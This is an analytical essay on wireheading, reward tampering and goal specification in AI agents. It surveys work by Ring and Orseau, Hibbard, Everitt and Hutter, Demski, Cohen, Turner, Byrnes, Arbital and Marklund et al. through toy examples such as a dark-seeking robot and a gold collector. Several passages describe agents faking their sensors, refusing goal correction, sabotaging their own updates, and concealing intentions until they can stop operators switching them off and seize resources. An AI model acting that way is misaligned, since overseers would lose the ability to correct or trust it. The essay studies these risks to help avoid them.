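An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box must use it once *P* is above about 0.67. At an average of 0.9, the threshold rises to about 0.91, because an agent that is already doing well has less to gain. The agent may switch at a lower *P*, because the calculation generously assumes that ordinary work could earn the full reward of 1 if there is no box.

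If the dark-seeking robot's reward falls steadily from 1 at a reading of 0 to 0 at a reading of 500, walking to the cellar earns it 0.891 on average. The formula then gives a threshold of 0.902 for using the tape, but the robot switches to the tape at 0.891, because walking earns no more than that even if the tape doesn't work.

Hibbard remarks that Ring and Orseau's arguments "are not complete proofs though they are written formally". Ring and Orseau are open about this and mostly present "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs. They assume that the agent has already explored enough to give the box a high probability. The inequality shows what a reward maximiser will do once it has reached that point, but a learner that never tried anything like the box might not reach it.

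Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's program, so that the agent has something to lose. They argue that in a simplified case, the best reward maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to keep its own program intact. The box gives it full reward as long as its program stays intact, and it needs to fake only the reward part of its observations, so it can still watch for threats. A wireheaded machine like this might work hard to stop anyone from switching it off, rather than sit idle.

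### Basing the score on a learned model

Hibbard's answer to the delusion box starts from how people seem to judge things they can't see. While writing the paper, Hibbard couldn't see or hear the family dogs, but believed they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. That judgement came from a mental model shaped by earlier observations. Hibbard cares about the dogs, and so has reason to avoid false observations that would make that model less accurate. Watching a film is harmless, because the viewer knows it is fiction and doesn't use it to update beliefs about the dogs.

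A *model-based utility function* works in two steps. The agent first finds the model *q* that best explains its history *h*, with a preference for shorter models. It then considers the hidden states *z* that the world might have gone through according to that model, and scores them:

*u*(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *v*(*h*, *z*),

where *v* is the score for a history together with one possible sequence of hidden states. The result still depends only on the history and the agent's prior assumptions. So a model scorer is, strictly speaking, a history scorer whose function includes a theory of where its observations come from. It has no access to the world that the other agents lack. In the taping example, its history tells it that it put tape on the sensor, and its model tells it that a low reading after that is no evidence of darkness.

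In one of Hibbard's two small examples, the agent observes a single variable that is either on or off. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random, and two hidden variables count the steps. The agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts the next value. If it keeps watching, it is certain to be right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of 0.875. It could replace its observations with anything it liked, but it leaves them alone because replacing them would make it lose track of the variable and average only 0.5.

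In the other example, the agent must match a variable it never observes directly, using two others it can see. The variables follow a fixed pattern, except that one of them takes an unexpected value 1% of the time. Faking the two visible variables would again remove the evidence the agent needs.

These examples show that an agent can calculate everything internally and still have no use for a delusion box. Hibbard acknowledges that they don't prove this for a broad class of agents. In both examples the agent avoids the box because it needs information. Hibbard notes that it would stop needing information if its environment were fully predictable and it had learned the pattern. It would then have no reason to avoid the box, though it would also gain nothing by using it. The agent also can't affect the variables it is scored on, so the examples don't test the choice between changing the world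 and changing the evidence. The dark-seeking robot faces that choice, and if its model is accurate, its calculation also gives it no reason to change the evidence instead of the world.

A designer who uses this approach has to write the goal before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard imagines a utility function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent has to find matches for "John Smith" and "healthy" in its learned model, and it may fail.

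Dropping rewards can also leave an agent with no best plan. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to utility functions over whole histories, and avoids this problem by requiring the functions to be continuous. Without this requirement, an agent might gain from taking a certain action once, and gain slightly more for each step it waits. Waiting one more step would then always be better, so the agent would have no best time to act.

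### Welch's objection to utility maximisers

In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey proposed replacing reward maximisers with *observation-utility maximisers*, which score predicted histories with a utility function that their designers supply. A reward maximiser tries to predict what reward its reward system will output, so a plan that changes the reward system can change the prediction. An observation-utility maximiser scores each predicted history with its current utility function, so a plan to replace that function gains nothing from the high scores that the replacement would give.

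Tyler (2011) announced the paper in a newsgroup thread, *Learning What to Value*, and Welch objected within hours that any real machine of this kind would need hardware to calculate the expected value. Welch argued that we can see such a machine as two machines, one that calculates the value and one that picks actions to maximise the first's output. The hardware is also part of the machine's environment, so a clever enough machine could alter it. Tyler thought such machines were likely to wirehead "unless special care is taken", but saw some advantage in building the scoring into the agent, since engineers could then put the goal in directly.

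Welch is right that the scoring hardware is part of the world, but the reply about the gold collector's counter applies here too. If the dark-seeking model scorer considered rewriting its scoring program to give every outcome the highest score, it would predict that the light would still be at 500 lux afterward. It would therefore give the rewrite the same low value as staying in the room.

Welch's picture of two machines does fit some designs. An engineer could build one part that produces a score and another that tries actions and learns which ones raise it. The score would be a reward for the learning part, and altering the scoring part would be one more way to raise it. Whether a machine works like this depends on how its parts use the score.

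Dewey was most interested in value learners, which start with many possible utility functions and use experience to weight them. *value learners and wireheading* explains that if the probabilities behave properly, the agent can't deliberately make one of the functions more likely to be the true one. But if designers give an agent a starting function and rules for updating it, the system can develop in surprising ways, including some that resemble wireheading.

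### Judging the future by present goals

The rewrite fails because the robot judges its future by the utility function it has when it chooses. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) traces this principle to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on machines that can rewrite any part of their own code. An ordinary reward maximiser adds up the rewards that its reward function will give at each later time, even if that function has changed by then, while Schmidhuber's machines score all later states with their current function.

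Heinisch tests several versions of this idea on the *Simpleton Gambit*, an offer devised by Orseau and Ring. The agent can have the maximum score forever if it agrees to become a simpleton that always takes the same action. Suppose an agent has ten steps left and normally earns 6 points a step. Its present utility function gives 0 points for each step it spends as a simpleton. If it accepts the offer, a new function will take over after the first step and give 10 points a step, whatever happens.

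With ten steps left, an agent that scores each step by the function it will have at that step accepts, because it expects 0 + 9 × 10 = 90 points from accepting and 60 from refusing. With two steps left, it would refuse, because accepting would earn 10 points and refusing 12. An agent that scores its whole future by the function it will have at the end always accepts, since it expects 100 points from accepting with ten steps left and 20 with two. An agent that uses its present function and correctly foresees what the simpleton will do always refuses, because it would get nothing by accepting.

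Heinisch at first preferred the agent that scores each step by the function it has at that step, and invited readers to find flaws in it. One reader replied that this agent would wirehead whenever it could steer itself towards a function that was easy to satisfy. Another proposed the agent that always refuses.

In a related result, Hibbard proved in 2012 that an agent that can change its own policy, including its utility function, will never do so if it only makes changes that are strict improvements by its current standards. The proof also assumes that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program and that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate.

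The agent may still not do what its designers want. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid world where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but they have mistakenly written a reward function that gives points for rocks. If the agent walks past a user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function on two of the squares.

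An ordinary reward maximiser changes its reward function so that both rocks and diamonds earn points, then collects both. Another agent evaluates future outcomes with its current reward function and foresees that changing the function would change its behaviour, so it avoids both the user and the two squares and keeps collecting rocks. This agent has no incentive to wirehead, but for the same reason it won't let anyone correct its goal.

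Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if it will always follow its current reward function, whatever happens. It has no reason to change or protect that function, so when its work takes it past the user, it accepts the correction and collects diamonds. This makes the agent easier to correct, but it also means the agent won't protect its goal from accidental changes.

These results depend on assumptions that might fail outside a grid. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the function, an agent might have reason, even by its present goal, to change the function to convince them that it would cooperate.

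### False evidence and true goals

An agent that judges everything by its present utility function can still feed that function false information, so Everitt and colleagues treat tampering with the inputs as a separate problem. In one of their examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. In another version of the grid world, the agent sees only four squares at a time and can add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering all four squares with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

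One solution is to base the reward on the agent's full history. In this grid, the reward function could give a reward only if the agent took one step up, moved right and stopped, which is the best way to deliver the real diamond. Such a function always exists if some fixed plan reliably does the task. But the designer would have to know the plan already, and could then just program the agent to follow it.

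Everitt and colleagues also consider Hibbard's proposal to score what the agent believes about the world. The agent's observations were accurate before it added the pictures, and it can clear its view again, so keeping track of the real diamonds helps its model predict its observations. The scoring function must then interpret those beliefs correctly. Suppose a model represents 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as the pair (0.9, 0.1). After further training, it might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A scoring function that still read the pair in the old order would then reward the opposite behaviour, although nothing outside the machine had changed.

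*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) builds on this work in a finite model of an agent that learns to care for someone. It measures care by the state of the person cared for, not by reports of that state, and tests the agent with a falsified report and with a hidden observation. The paper leaves open whether a large model that receives language or other raw input would form the necessary internal description of the person.

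### A goal about the world that still permits wireheading

A machine's sensors are part of the world too. In an appendix to their 2016 paper, Everitt and Hutter use this fact to show that a utility function over states of the world doesn't guarantee protection from wireheading.

They divide each state of the world into two parts. One is the *inner state*, which for a chess-playing agent includes the position on the board. The other is the state of the agent's reward sensor, which they describe by a function *d* that turns the true reward into the reward the agent observes. A working sensor leaves the number unchanged, while a sensor stuck at 1 turns every number into 1. Suppose the true reward in state *s* is *u′*(*s*), and someone gives the agent the utility function

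*u*(*s*) = *d*(*u′*(*s*)).

Suppose an agent plays a board game, and its utility is highest when a sensor meant to detect wins reads 1. This utility is a function of the state of the world, and the agent may have a perfectly accurate model of that world. But the states with the highest utility include all those in which the sensor is stuck at 1, whatever is on the board, so the agent will jam the sensor at 1 if that is easier than winning.

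The dark-seeking robot's utility function might likewise give the highest score to states of the world in which its own photocell has a low reading. The photocell is as external to the robot's world model as the cellar is, and the better the model, the more reliably the robot will tape over the photocell. So Welch's robot can be said to have a goal about the world after all, but the goal concerns a small piece of equipment attached to the robot.

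Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent has no incentive to tamper with its sensor if its utility function depends only on the inner state. For example, a chess player that scores only the board gains nothing by breaking its sensor. The proof is short because the sensor's state drops out of the sum. The hard part is separating the sensor from everything else inside a model that the designer may be unable to read, such as a neural network. Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter privately that model-based utility functions were different in spirit from their version, though they thought a similar argument applied to both.

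They also point out that the faulty utility function is consistent with every reward the agent will ever observe, whether or not its sensor is working. An agent that tries to learn its utility function from rewards therefore can't rule out the faulty one by collecting more rewards.

### Pointing at a bridge

Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) explains which of these problems an observation-utility agent solves. Demski calls a reward maximiser's incentive to hack its reward system the "easy problem of wireheading". An observation-utility agent solves this problem because it scores plans with its present utility function instead of trying to predict the scoring system's later output.

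In what Demski calls the "hard problem", the utility function refers to something the agent can manipulate, such as how much a person likes a plan. If the dark-seeking robot scored futures by how dark its owner believed the room to be, it would have no reason to change its scoring program, but it might blindfold the owner.

An observation-utility agent can still fool its own camera. Demski imagines engineers training a neural network to recognise successful bridge-building from what the camera shows, and using it to score an agent's plans. The agent could play a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. The engineers could add training examples of television screens labelled as failures, but they couldn't anticipate every trick, especially if the agent kept learning while the network stayed the same.

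Demski's next proposal is close to Hibbard's. The agent first learns a model of the world by trying to predict its observations, with no goal in mind. It then learns which states of the model count as building a bridge, using examples that people have labelled. When this agent considers a new way of fooling its camera, it might reject the plan because it doesn't involve building a bridge, which is the right reason.

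But the labels are also part of the world. Suppose a trainer labels 1,000 situations for the dark-seeking robot as dark or not dark, and gets 10 of them wrong. The idea "it is dark here" fits 990 of the labels, while "this is one of the situations that the trainer labelled dark" fits all 1,000. If the trainer made no mistakes, both ideas would fit equally well. So the robot might learn a goal about the labelling process, even though it has an accurate model and scores the states of that model.

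One reader of Demski's post compared this to a system that learns to play the piano in a green room and concludes that the room has to be green. The trainer could fix that by moving the piano to a different room. The labels are a harder problem because every training example has one. To separate being a bridge from being labelled a bridge, the trainer would need a bridge that people had labelled as not a bridge, and that label would teach the agent the wrong thing about bridges.

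Demski suggests asking people to judge the agent's hypotheses as well as its examples. They could consider imaginary worlds where someone builds a bridge and nobody labels it. If they say it still counts as a bridge, then the hypothesis that a bridge is whatever gets labeled as one is wrong. For this to work, the agent would have to explain its model in terms people can understand, which Demski expects to be a large problem in its own right.

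*The Pointers Problem* examines the same difficulty in a simple agent whose utility depends on *latent variables*, the parts of a world model that nobody observes directly. It argues that the conceptually difficult part is connecting values to the model, because a designer may know exactly what they want and still have no way to say which part of the machine's model corresponds to it.

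## Whether a reward can tell a learner what it was for

A designer who can't point to gold in a machine's world model can still reward the machine whenever it brings some back. In the exchange with Welch on 29 May 2009, Tyler described a difficulty with this. An agent trained this way might think either that its goal was to find gold atoms or that its goal was to maximise its reward signal. If a reward reliably follows each find, the agent has no easy way to tell which idea is better. If it then took a lot of drugs, it might notice that it could feel good without gold, and decide that drugs were more fun.

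Tyler wondered whether a learner could settle on gold as its goal before that happened. If its rewards matched its finds closely enough, it might come to see its goal as something in the world, and keep that goal when small mismatches appeared later. Tyler asked whether this was how some people come to avoid cocaine, and whether such a goal would last if the learner became much smarter.

### Evidence that fits both ideas

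Suppose a gold-collecting robot gets a reward whenever a circuit in its hopper closes, and a nugget normally closes it. Let G be the hypothesis that finding gold brings the reward, and C the hypothesis that the circuit brings it, whatever closes the circuit. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after some data:

P(G | data) / P(C | data) = P(G) / P(C) × P(data | G) / P(data | C).

If the robot starts out thinking G is four times as likely as C and then collects 1,000 nuggets, it gets 1,000 rewards. Both hypotheses predicted every reward, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds are still 4 to 1. Collecting more nuggets would not change the odds, which depend entirely on what the robot believed at the start.

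Then a loose wire closes the circuit while the hopper is empty, and a reward arrives. If the chance of this was 1% under G, to allow for faults, and 99% under C, the odds of G against C, which 1,000 ordinary cases had left at 4 to 1, become 4 × 1/99, or about 1 to 25. Only a robot with Tyler's prior of 1 for G would not change its belief.

But the robot has learned from the loose wire only what causes its rewards. The owner of the mine would say that the counter was faulty, and would still think the mine was for gold. The robot could likewise suppose that its makers want gold, that the reward is their report of it, and that a loose wire can make the report false. This hypothesis can match C on every reward, including the one from the loose wire, so more rewards won't show which is right, as with Everitt and Hutter's faulty utility function. The robot would need other evidence, such as seeing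 its makers mend the wire, and a reason to care what they wanted.

### A number on a box

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) base an argument about very capable agents on this ambiguity. They conclude that an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes can never separate the message from what the message refers to. If people send a large reward to show that they are satisfied, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them.

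Michael Cohen explained the set-up in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays an always accurate number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives it as its reward. The agent has to learn how its actions affect the number, because nobody can give it a complete model of the real world.

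The agent's reward equals the number on the box in the *distal model* and the number in the camera's image in the *proximal model*. Cohen took the names from the distal content problem in philosophy. Both models fit the agent's whole history, but the agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, so the distal model is wrong.

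The magic box's measure is perfect, so the usual excuse that the designers chose a poor one does not apply. But the measure still has to reach the agent through some physical device.

The argument depends on six assumptions, which Cohen restates in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* ("X-risk" means existential risk).

| Assumption | A case where it could fail |
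|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do | A system with one narrow task may not need to |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts accordingly | A pessimistic agent expects the worst from anything new |
| It has no large bias against the proximal model | An agent knows only a chessboard |
| Testing the two models is cheap | An agent cares only about its next few rewards, or has stopped learning |
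| If no theoretical argument rules something out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it | The agent and its operator are sealed in a room together |
| The agent can beat a weaker opponent at any game it is possible to win | The agent is no cleverer than people |

The step from an ambiguous reward to the proximal model depends mostly on the assumptions about bias and testing. The last two assumptions concern only whether the agent could succeed in acting on that model.

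A chess program would have a large bias toward the distal model. "I get a reward for winning" is a much simpler account of its experience than one that includes the Earth, a computer and a memory cell that records wins. It would also be hard to test the two models against each other using only pawn moves. Cohen therefore expects a chess program to take the distal model for granted. An agent that works in the real world already has to know about cameras and computers, so the proximal model adds little to what it must represent.

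How cheap a test is depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose honest work earns 0.5 a step, and holding up a card that reads 1 would earn 1 a step if the proximal model is right. A test costs one step's reward. If the agent gives the proximal model a probability of *p* and has *n* steps left, the test gains it

0.5 × *p* × (*n* − 1) − 0.5,

which is positive when *p* × (*n* − 1) is more than 1. An agent that thinks the proximal model has a 1% chance should test it if it has more than 101 steps left. With five steps left, it should test only if the chance is above 25%.

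This calculation ignores the people in the room, who would object to the card and switch the agent off. Cohen therefore expects a capable agent to do nothing noticeable until it can stop them from intervening. After that, it could always make its reward a little more certain by using more resources, for instance to guard the camera against comets. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly argues that such an agent might pursue ordinary rewards before a takeover only to avoid suspicion.

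In the essay, Cohen treats the assumptions as uncertain, giving a 25% chance that the assumption about bias fails for at least 35% of very advanced agents whose builders aren't trying to avoid it, and a 30% chance that the assumption that testing requires little sacrifice fails for at least 30% of them. These guesses are deliberately optimistic, and nobody has made measurements that could replace them.

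The argument seems strong as an account of what the agent would learn. If the agent looks for whatever predicts its rewards, and it can run the test, it will end up with the proximal model. But to conclude that it will tamper, we must also assume that it chooses its actions by the reward it predicts. The paper's agent does this by definition, so whether training produces such agents remains an open question.

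### Reward as a trainer of habits

Alex Turner, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the theory of reinforcement learning, thinks a learner usually doesn't find out from a reward what the reward was for. *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner's 2022 essay, defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. The essay is about methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without giving it a model for planning. In these methods, the training program uses the reward to determine which computations to strengthen. Turner suggests calling the reward a "cognition-updater" to avoid the associations of the word "reward".

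In Turner's example, a person presses a button whenever an AI puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the AI to do so, such as recognising rubbish and moving the arm towards it. Later the AI learns that the button changes its habits, and considers pressing it. It can predict that pressing the button would make it do so more in future, but nothing in its training has made it want that. A button-pressing AI would also leave rubbish on the floor, so an AI that cares about tidiness has a reason not to press it.

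Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects equally for anything that always goes with reward. If the goal in a game is the only red object, training equally favours agents that seek the goal, red things or reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people have that as their main aim.

Theorems show that some learning methods end up with the best possible policy for collecting reward. Turner points out that these theorems hold only if the learner finds out about everything that would be rewarding. If they applied to people, anyone who would find cocaine extremely rewarding would eventually cross the world to get it. Real learners don't try every action, and one that did would soon destroy itself. Turner advises keeping the button away from the AI until the AI can foresee what pressing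 it would do, much as parents keep cocaine away from a baby.

Turner concedes that AIXI seeks reward, but doubts that trained systems tend to. Turner also concedes that most people, unless they were very hungry, would probably choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. The essay doesn't analyse systems that start as language models. This is a serious gap, because a language model is trained on text about rewards before it receives any. If it already has thoughts about getting reward, training could strengthen those along with its other thoughts.

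Cohen's main reply describes an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 tries at each. To do well, it has to use its early scores to work out what brings success, then do more of it. Cohen argues that this is the same as deliberately maximising reward, and that an agent that had learned this strategy in games would try it elsewhere. Cohen thinks evolution has simply been too slow to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a training program with a world model can invent situations that have never happened and correct the learner's behaviour in them.

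The games show that a capable learner must use reward as evidence, but not that it must prefer the evidence to what the evidence is about. A doctor may watch a patient's temperature closely to see which treatment works without wanting to lower the reading by putting the thermometer in ice. But the doctor began with an idea of health. An agent new to a game may have no comparable idea, and Cohen could fairly ask how it would come to think that the score stood for something else.

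Cohen and Turner are closer here than they seem. In the interview, Cohen says that "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" describe the same machine if the machine is fully convinced. Cohen thinks such conviction requires an enormous bias, and that an agent so dogmatic about one hypothesis would be dogmatic about others and perform badly. Turner in effect thinks that ordinary training creates the bias, because it strengthens habits of tidying long before the agent knows what a reward is. Bayes' rule can't settle the disagreement because it doesn't determine where a prior comes from.

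Turner and Cohen also disagree about where human values come from. Turner thinks people learn most of their values from reward and then refuse to wirehead because of those values. Cohen thinks evolution built in many of the values directly, and gives the example of people who feel sexual attraction before anyone has touched them romantically. If Cohen is right, we can infer little from our attachment to the real world about a machine that has only its rewards to learn from. But the example doesn't rule out the possibility that evolution built in the rewards and left people to learn the values.

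Some of the dispute comes from using the word "goal" for two things. *Two notions of a goal* separates the states an agent aims for from the measure of success that shapes those aims. If a system stops learning at release, only the aims still guide its behaviour, but if it keeps learning, as people do, the measure continues to change the aims.

### What a planner comes to want

Turner's argument is weakest for agents that plan with a world model, since they can easily foresee a reward and pursue it. Steven Byrnes, who thinks human brains learn in roughly this way, argues in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that even these agents generally aren't trying to maximise their reward signal.

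Byrnes imagines an agent that starts with no desires, and a demon that edits the agent's desires. The demon stands for the part of the program that updates the agent's estimates of value. The agent makes plans using its world model and chooses the ones it finds most desirable. The demon sees only the reward and how desirable the agent found what just happened. It doesn't understand the world or the agent's thoughts. If the agent gave an event 10 points and the reward was −5, the demon lowers the desirability of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time. The agent and the demon together work to increase reward, but the agent itself wants things in its world model, which might be gold, candy or company.

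A clever agent will have an idea of the reward signal, so the signal itself could be one of the things that earn credit for reward. Byrnes distinguishes a *weak wireheading drive*, a wish for more reward if all else is equal, from a *strong* one, where the agent cares about nothing else. Byrnes thinks the weak kind is more likely, since other things will usually have earned credit too.

One reason is what Byrnes calls "finders keepers". A child learns early that eating candy predicts a certain reward. An adult may learn that some signal in the brain predicts it equally well, but by then eating candy already accounts for the reward, so there is no prediction error left to correct.

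A simple update rule shows the effect. Suppose the robot assigns points to each thing it notices and expects a reward equal to their total. When the reward is larger than expected, the rule adds half the difference to each thing's points. A nugget brings a reward of 10. If the robot notices only the gold, the gold's points rise from 0 to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, towards 10. If the robot then starts noticing its counter, which goes up at the same moment, the counter gains almost nothing because the robot already expects nearly 10. Had it noticed both from the start, each would have received 5. The rewards are the same in both cases, which differ only in when the robot starts noticing the counter.

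This changes if a loose wire makes the counter go up without any gold. The first time this happens, the robot expects 0, gets 10, and gives the counter 5 points. At the next nugget it expects 15 and gets 10, so gold and the counter each lose 2.5. Gold now has 7.5 and the counter 2.5, so the robot has a weak drive to wirehead. If the wire keeps slipping, the counter will end up with all 10 points and gold with none. Cohen's agent reached the same result by experimenting.

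A robot that plans might foresee this. While it still wants gold, it has a reason to mend the wire, and perhaps to stop the demon from making more changes. Byrnes expects such agents to sabotage the demon unless they come to approve of its work. Sabotage would protect a mistaken goal as well as it would protect the goal of finding gold.

What a learner comes to value also depends on how well it understands where its reward comes from. Suppose it gets a reward whenever someone presses a certain button. A less intelligent learner may value a video of the button as much as the button itself, because they look alike. But the video brings no reward, so its appeal will fade if the learner can tell the two apart. A smarter learner may therefore value the button rather than the sight of it. An even smarter learner will know that a wire runs from the button to its reward circuit, and might value the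 signal in the wire instead. Designers would have to make the learner smart enough to distinguish the button from the video while keeping it from pursuing the signal in the wire, which seems difficult.

The reply is that knowing about the wire doesn't create a desire to short it, since an agent that judges the plan by its present desires will see that the plan brings no button presses. I find this convincing as long as the agent leaves the wire alone. If it shorts the wire even once, by accident or out of curiosity, the reward that follows will make the wire more attractive, just as the missing reward made the video less attractive. Nothing in the rewards identifies the button, rather than the wire, as what the agent should want.

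### One apricot on a plate

Arbital's apricot example has the same problem but adds a person, the observer who presses the reward button. The machine could deceive the observer with an easily made fake, take over the button, change what a press does to its input, or take over the input itself. A weak machine can do none of these, so for it the reward and the apricot always occur together.

Arbital turns this into a toy problem. Hidden variables describe the environment, and one of them represents whether there is an apricot on the plate. The agent receives a complicated input, like a camera picture, and a simple reward. During early training, the designers limit its actions, for example by capping every output at 0.5 out of a possible 1. Under this limit, the agent gets a reward exactly when there is an apricot. The designers then remove the limit, and stronger actions give the agent easier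 ways to get the reward without an apricot.

With ordinary training, one would expect the agent to produce apricots at first and later switch to easier ways of getting reward. A solution would be an agent that uses its new strength to produce apricots more effectively. Switching off the agent's learning doesn't count as a solution, because it would then stop improving at the task. Nor does giving it a sensor it can never interfere with, because it might learn to seek that sensor's reading instead of apricots.

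One approach is to train the agent not to tamper. The designers lift the limits gradually, and each step opens a new way to cheat. At first, a second signal marks fake rewards. Later, the designers turn this signal off to see whether the agent has learned to avoid cheating in general. In the interview, Cohen considered a similar idea, a button that means "this reward doesn't count". The proximal model can accommodate the button by adding "unless someone presses that button". But each exception makes the model more complicated, and Cohen thought it worth finding out whether enough exceptions could create a bias against that model.

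The other approach is to have the agent identify the cause of its observations while it is still passive and can't interfere with them, then make that cause its goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, writes on the Arbital page that training against tampering is easier to try, but might only teach an agent not to interfere with its own signals. If a stranger began playing with the reward button, Yudkowsky would trust an agent more if it had identified the apricot as the cause. The stranger's interference would be a good extra test, because an agent that has only learned to leave the button alone has no reason to discount someone else's presses.

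Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* describes what a demonstration would need, with strawberries as the example. The learner must have a causal model of its environment and be able to learn concepts at any level of that model, including patterns in its own sense data. It must be able to learn a goal and pursue it, and it must also be able to fool its own senses or make fake strawberries. The learner passes if it still pursues only real strawberries.

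Each requirement rules out an easy way to pass. A robot that can't reach its camera will never cover it, whatever its goal is. If the designers write "strawberry" into the robot's model by hand, we can't tell from its success whether it could have learned the concept from pictures.

Existing experiments and models meet some of these requirements. In the grid world from Everitt and colleagues, an agent can fool itself by covering its view with fake diamonds, but in their solution the designers supply the rule for scoring the agent's beliefs. Cohen objects that the solution also depends on giving the agent an accurate world model, which nobody can write for the real world. The 2026 model of an agent that learns to care for someone includes a falsified report, but it does not solve the hard part of Arbital's test, which is forming the concept from raw input.

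### When digging becomes the goal

A learner can also mistake a step toward the goal for the goal itself, and so misread what a reward was for, even when every signal is accurate and nobody tampers with anything. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how bad the results can be.

Their example has three states, which we can think of as stages in a gold hunt. Wandering is worth 0 to the owner, clearing rock above a seam is worth −1, and lifting out the gold is worth a large amount, say 20. A robot looking for a seam has a 1% chance of finding one at each step, so it wanders for 100 steps on average. It can then clear rock indefinitely, or lift the gold at the next step and go back to wandering. The best policy averages 102 steps per round and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step.

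Suppose the robot's reward function is right about everything except clearing rock, which it scores as +1 instead of −1. Under this function, a full round earns 21 points, or about 0.21 a step, while clearing rock forever earns 1 a step. So the robot stays at the seam and never lifts the gold. Its owner loses 1 at every step, which is the worst possible result in this example.

A robot could get such a reward function from people's choices. In a common method, people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and a program searches for rewards that would explain their choices, assuming that people judge only what happens in each clip. But people will probably prefer a clip of a robot clearing rock above a gold seam to one of a robot wandering, because gold is likely to come next. The program then assigns the value of the gold to the clearing.

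Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose in this way between single steps, and the comparisons connect all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward for a state is the state's *value*, plus a constant. A state's value includes all the rewards a person expects to follow from it. More data of the same kind won't fix the error, because the program misinterprets the choices. They also prove that in the three-state example, mixing even a small fixed share of value into the reward leads to the worst result if the final prize is large enough and hard enough to reach again.

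These results are exact only for simple cases. The theorem about small errors covers just the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of confusing reward with value to be too strict for real systems. They point to something similar in an earlier experiment with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. A system with a learned reward function received more reward as it climbed, then stayed at the top of the ladder instead of going on.

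In the gold hunt, the rock is part of the outside world, just like the gold, so a robot that clears rock forever has a goal about the world. It would pass a test that only checked whether it fools its own sensors. To correct the robot's goal, the program that learns from people's choices would have to separate what people want from what they expect will lead to it. Marklund and colleagues think future systems might do this to some extent, but doubt they could do it perfectly.

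## Finding gold inside a model the machine has learned

A designer who doesn't trust rewards could score the states of the machine's world model instead, but the scoring rule would have to find the part of the model that represents gold. If the designer built the model by hand, the rule can read a variable the designer named "gold". A model the machine has learned has no such names. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) describes the internal states of learned models as continuous and high-dimensional, with "no built-in semantic vocabulary".

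Suppose a model keeps track of a hopper that holds 7 gold nuggets and 3 lumps of pyrite. One version stores the two counts, 7 and 3. Another stores their sum and difference, 10 and 4. When the robot adds a gold nugget, the first version changes to 8 and 3, and the second to 11 and 5. The two versions make the same predictions, since anyone can calculate either pair of numbers from the other. But a rule that reads the first number as the amount of gold would be correct only for the first version.

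*SJEPA* (2026) proves in general that rewriting a learned model in different variables doesn't affect its predictions, as long as the change is reversible. The paper suggests preferring the variables that make the model's rules simplest to describe, but adds that these may not be the physically meaningful ones.

### Gold in three ontologies

Even a rule that finds the right variable may stop working when the machine improves its ontology. Suppose a gold-collecting robot's first model describes things only by colour, shine and weight, and gold is anything yellow, shiny and heavier than ordinary rock. Its second model describes chemical elements and their reactions, and gold is an element that resists most acids. In its third model, gold consists of atoms with 79 protons. The table shows how many grams of gold each rule would find in 100 grams of various materials.

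| Material | Heavy, yellow and shiny | Element that resists most acids | Atoms with 79 protons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure gold nugget | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pyrite | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gold chloride, a red salt | 0 | 65 | 65 |
| Yellow 18-carat gold | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| White 18-carat gold, alloyed with nickel | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Platinum | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Stable gold made from mercury in a reactor | 100 | 100 | 100 |

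Under the second rule, the salt contains gold because a chemist could recover the element from it. The rule also counts platinum as gold, since platinum resists most acids too, so the designer would have to add something like "and is yellow when pure". Reactors can make gold-198, which has 79 protons and one more neutron than ordinary gold, and which decays into mercury with a half-life of 2.7 days. The third rule counts all of a fresh sample as gold, but most of it would be mercury within a week.

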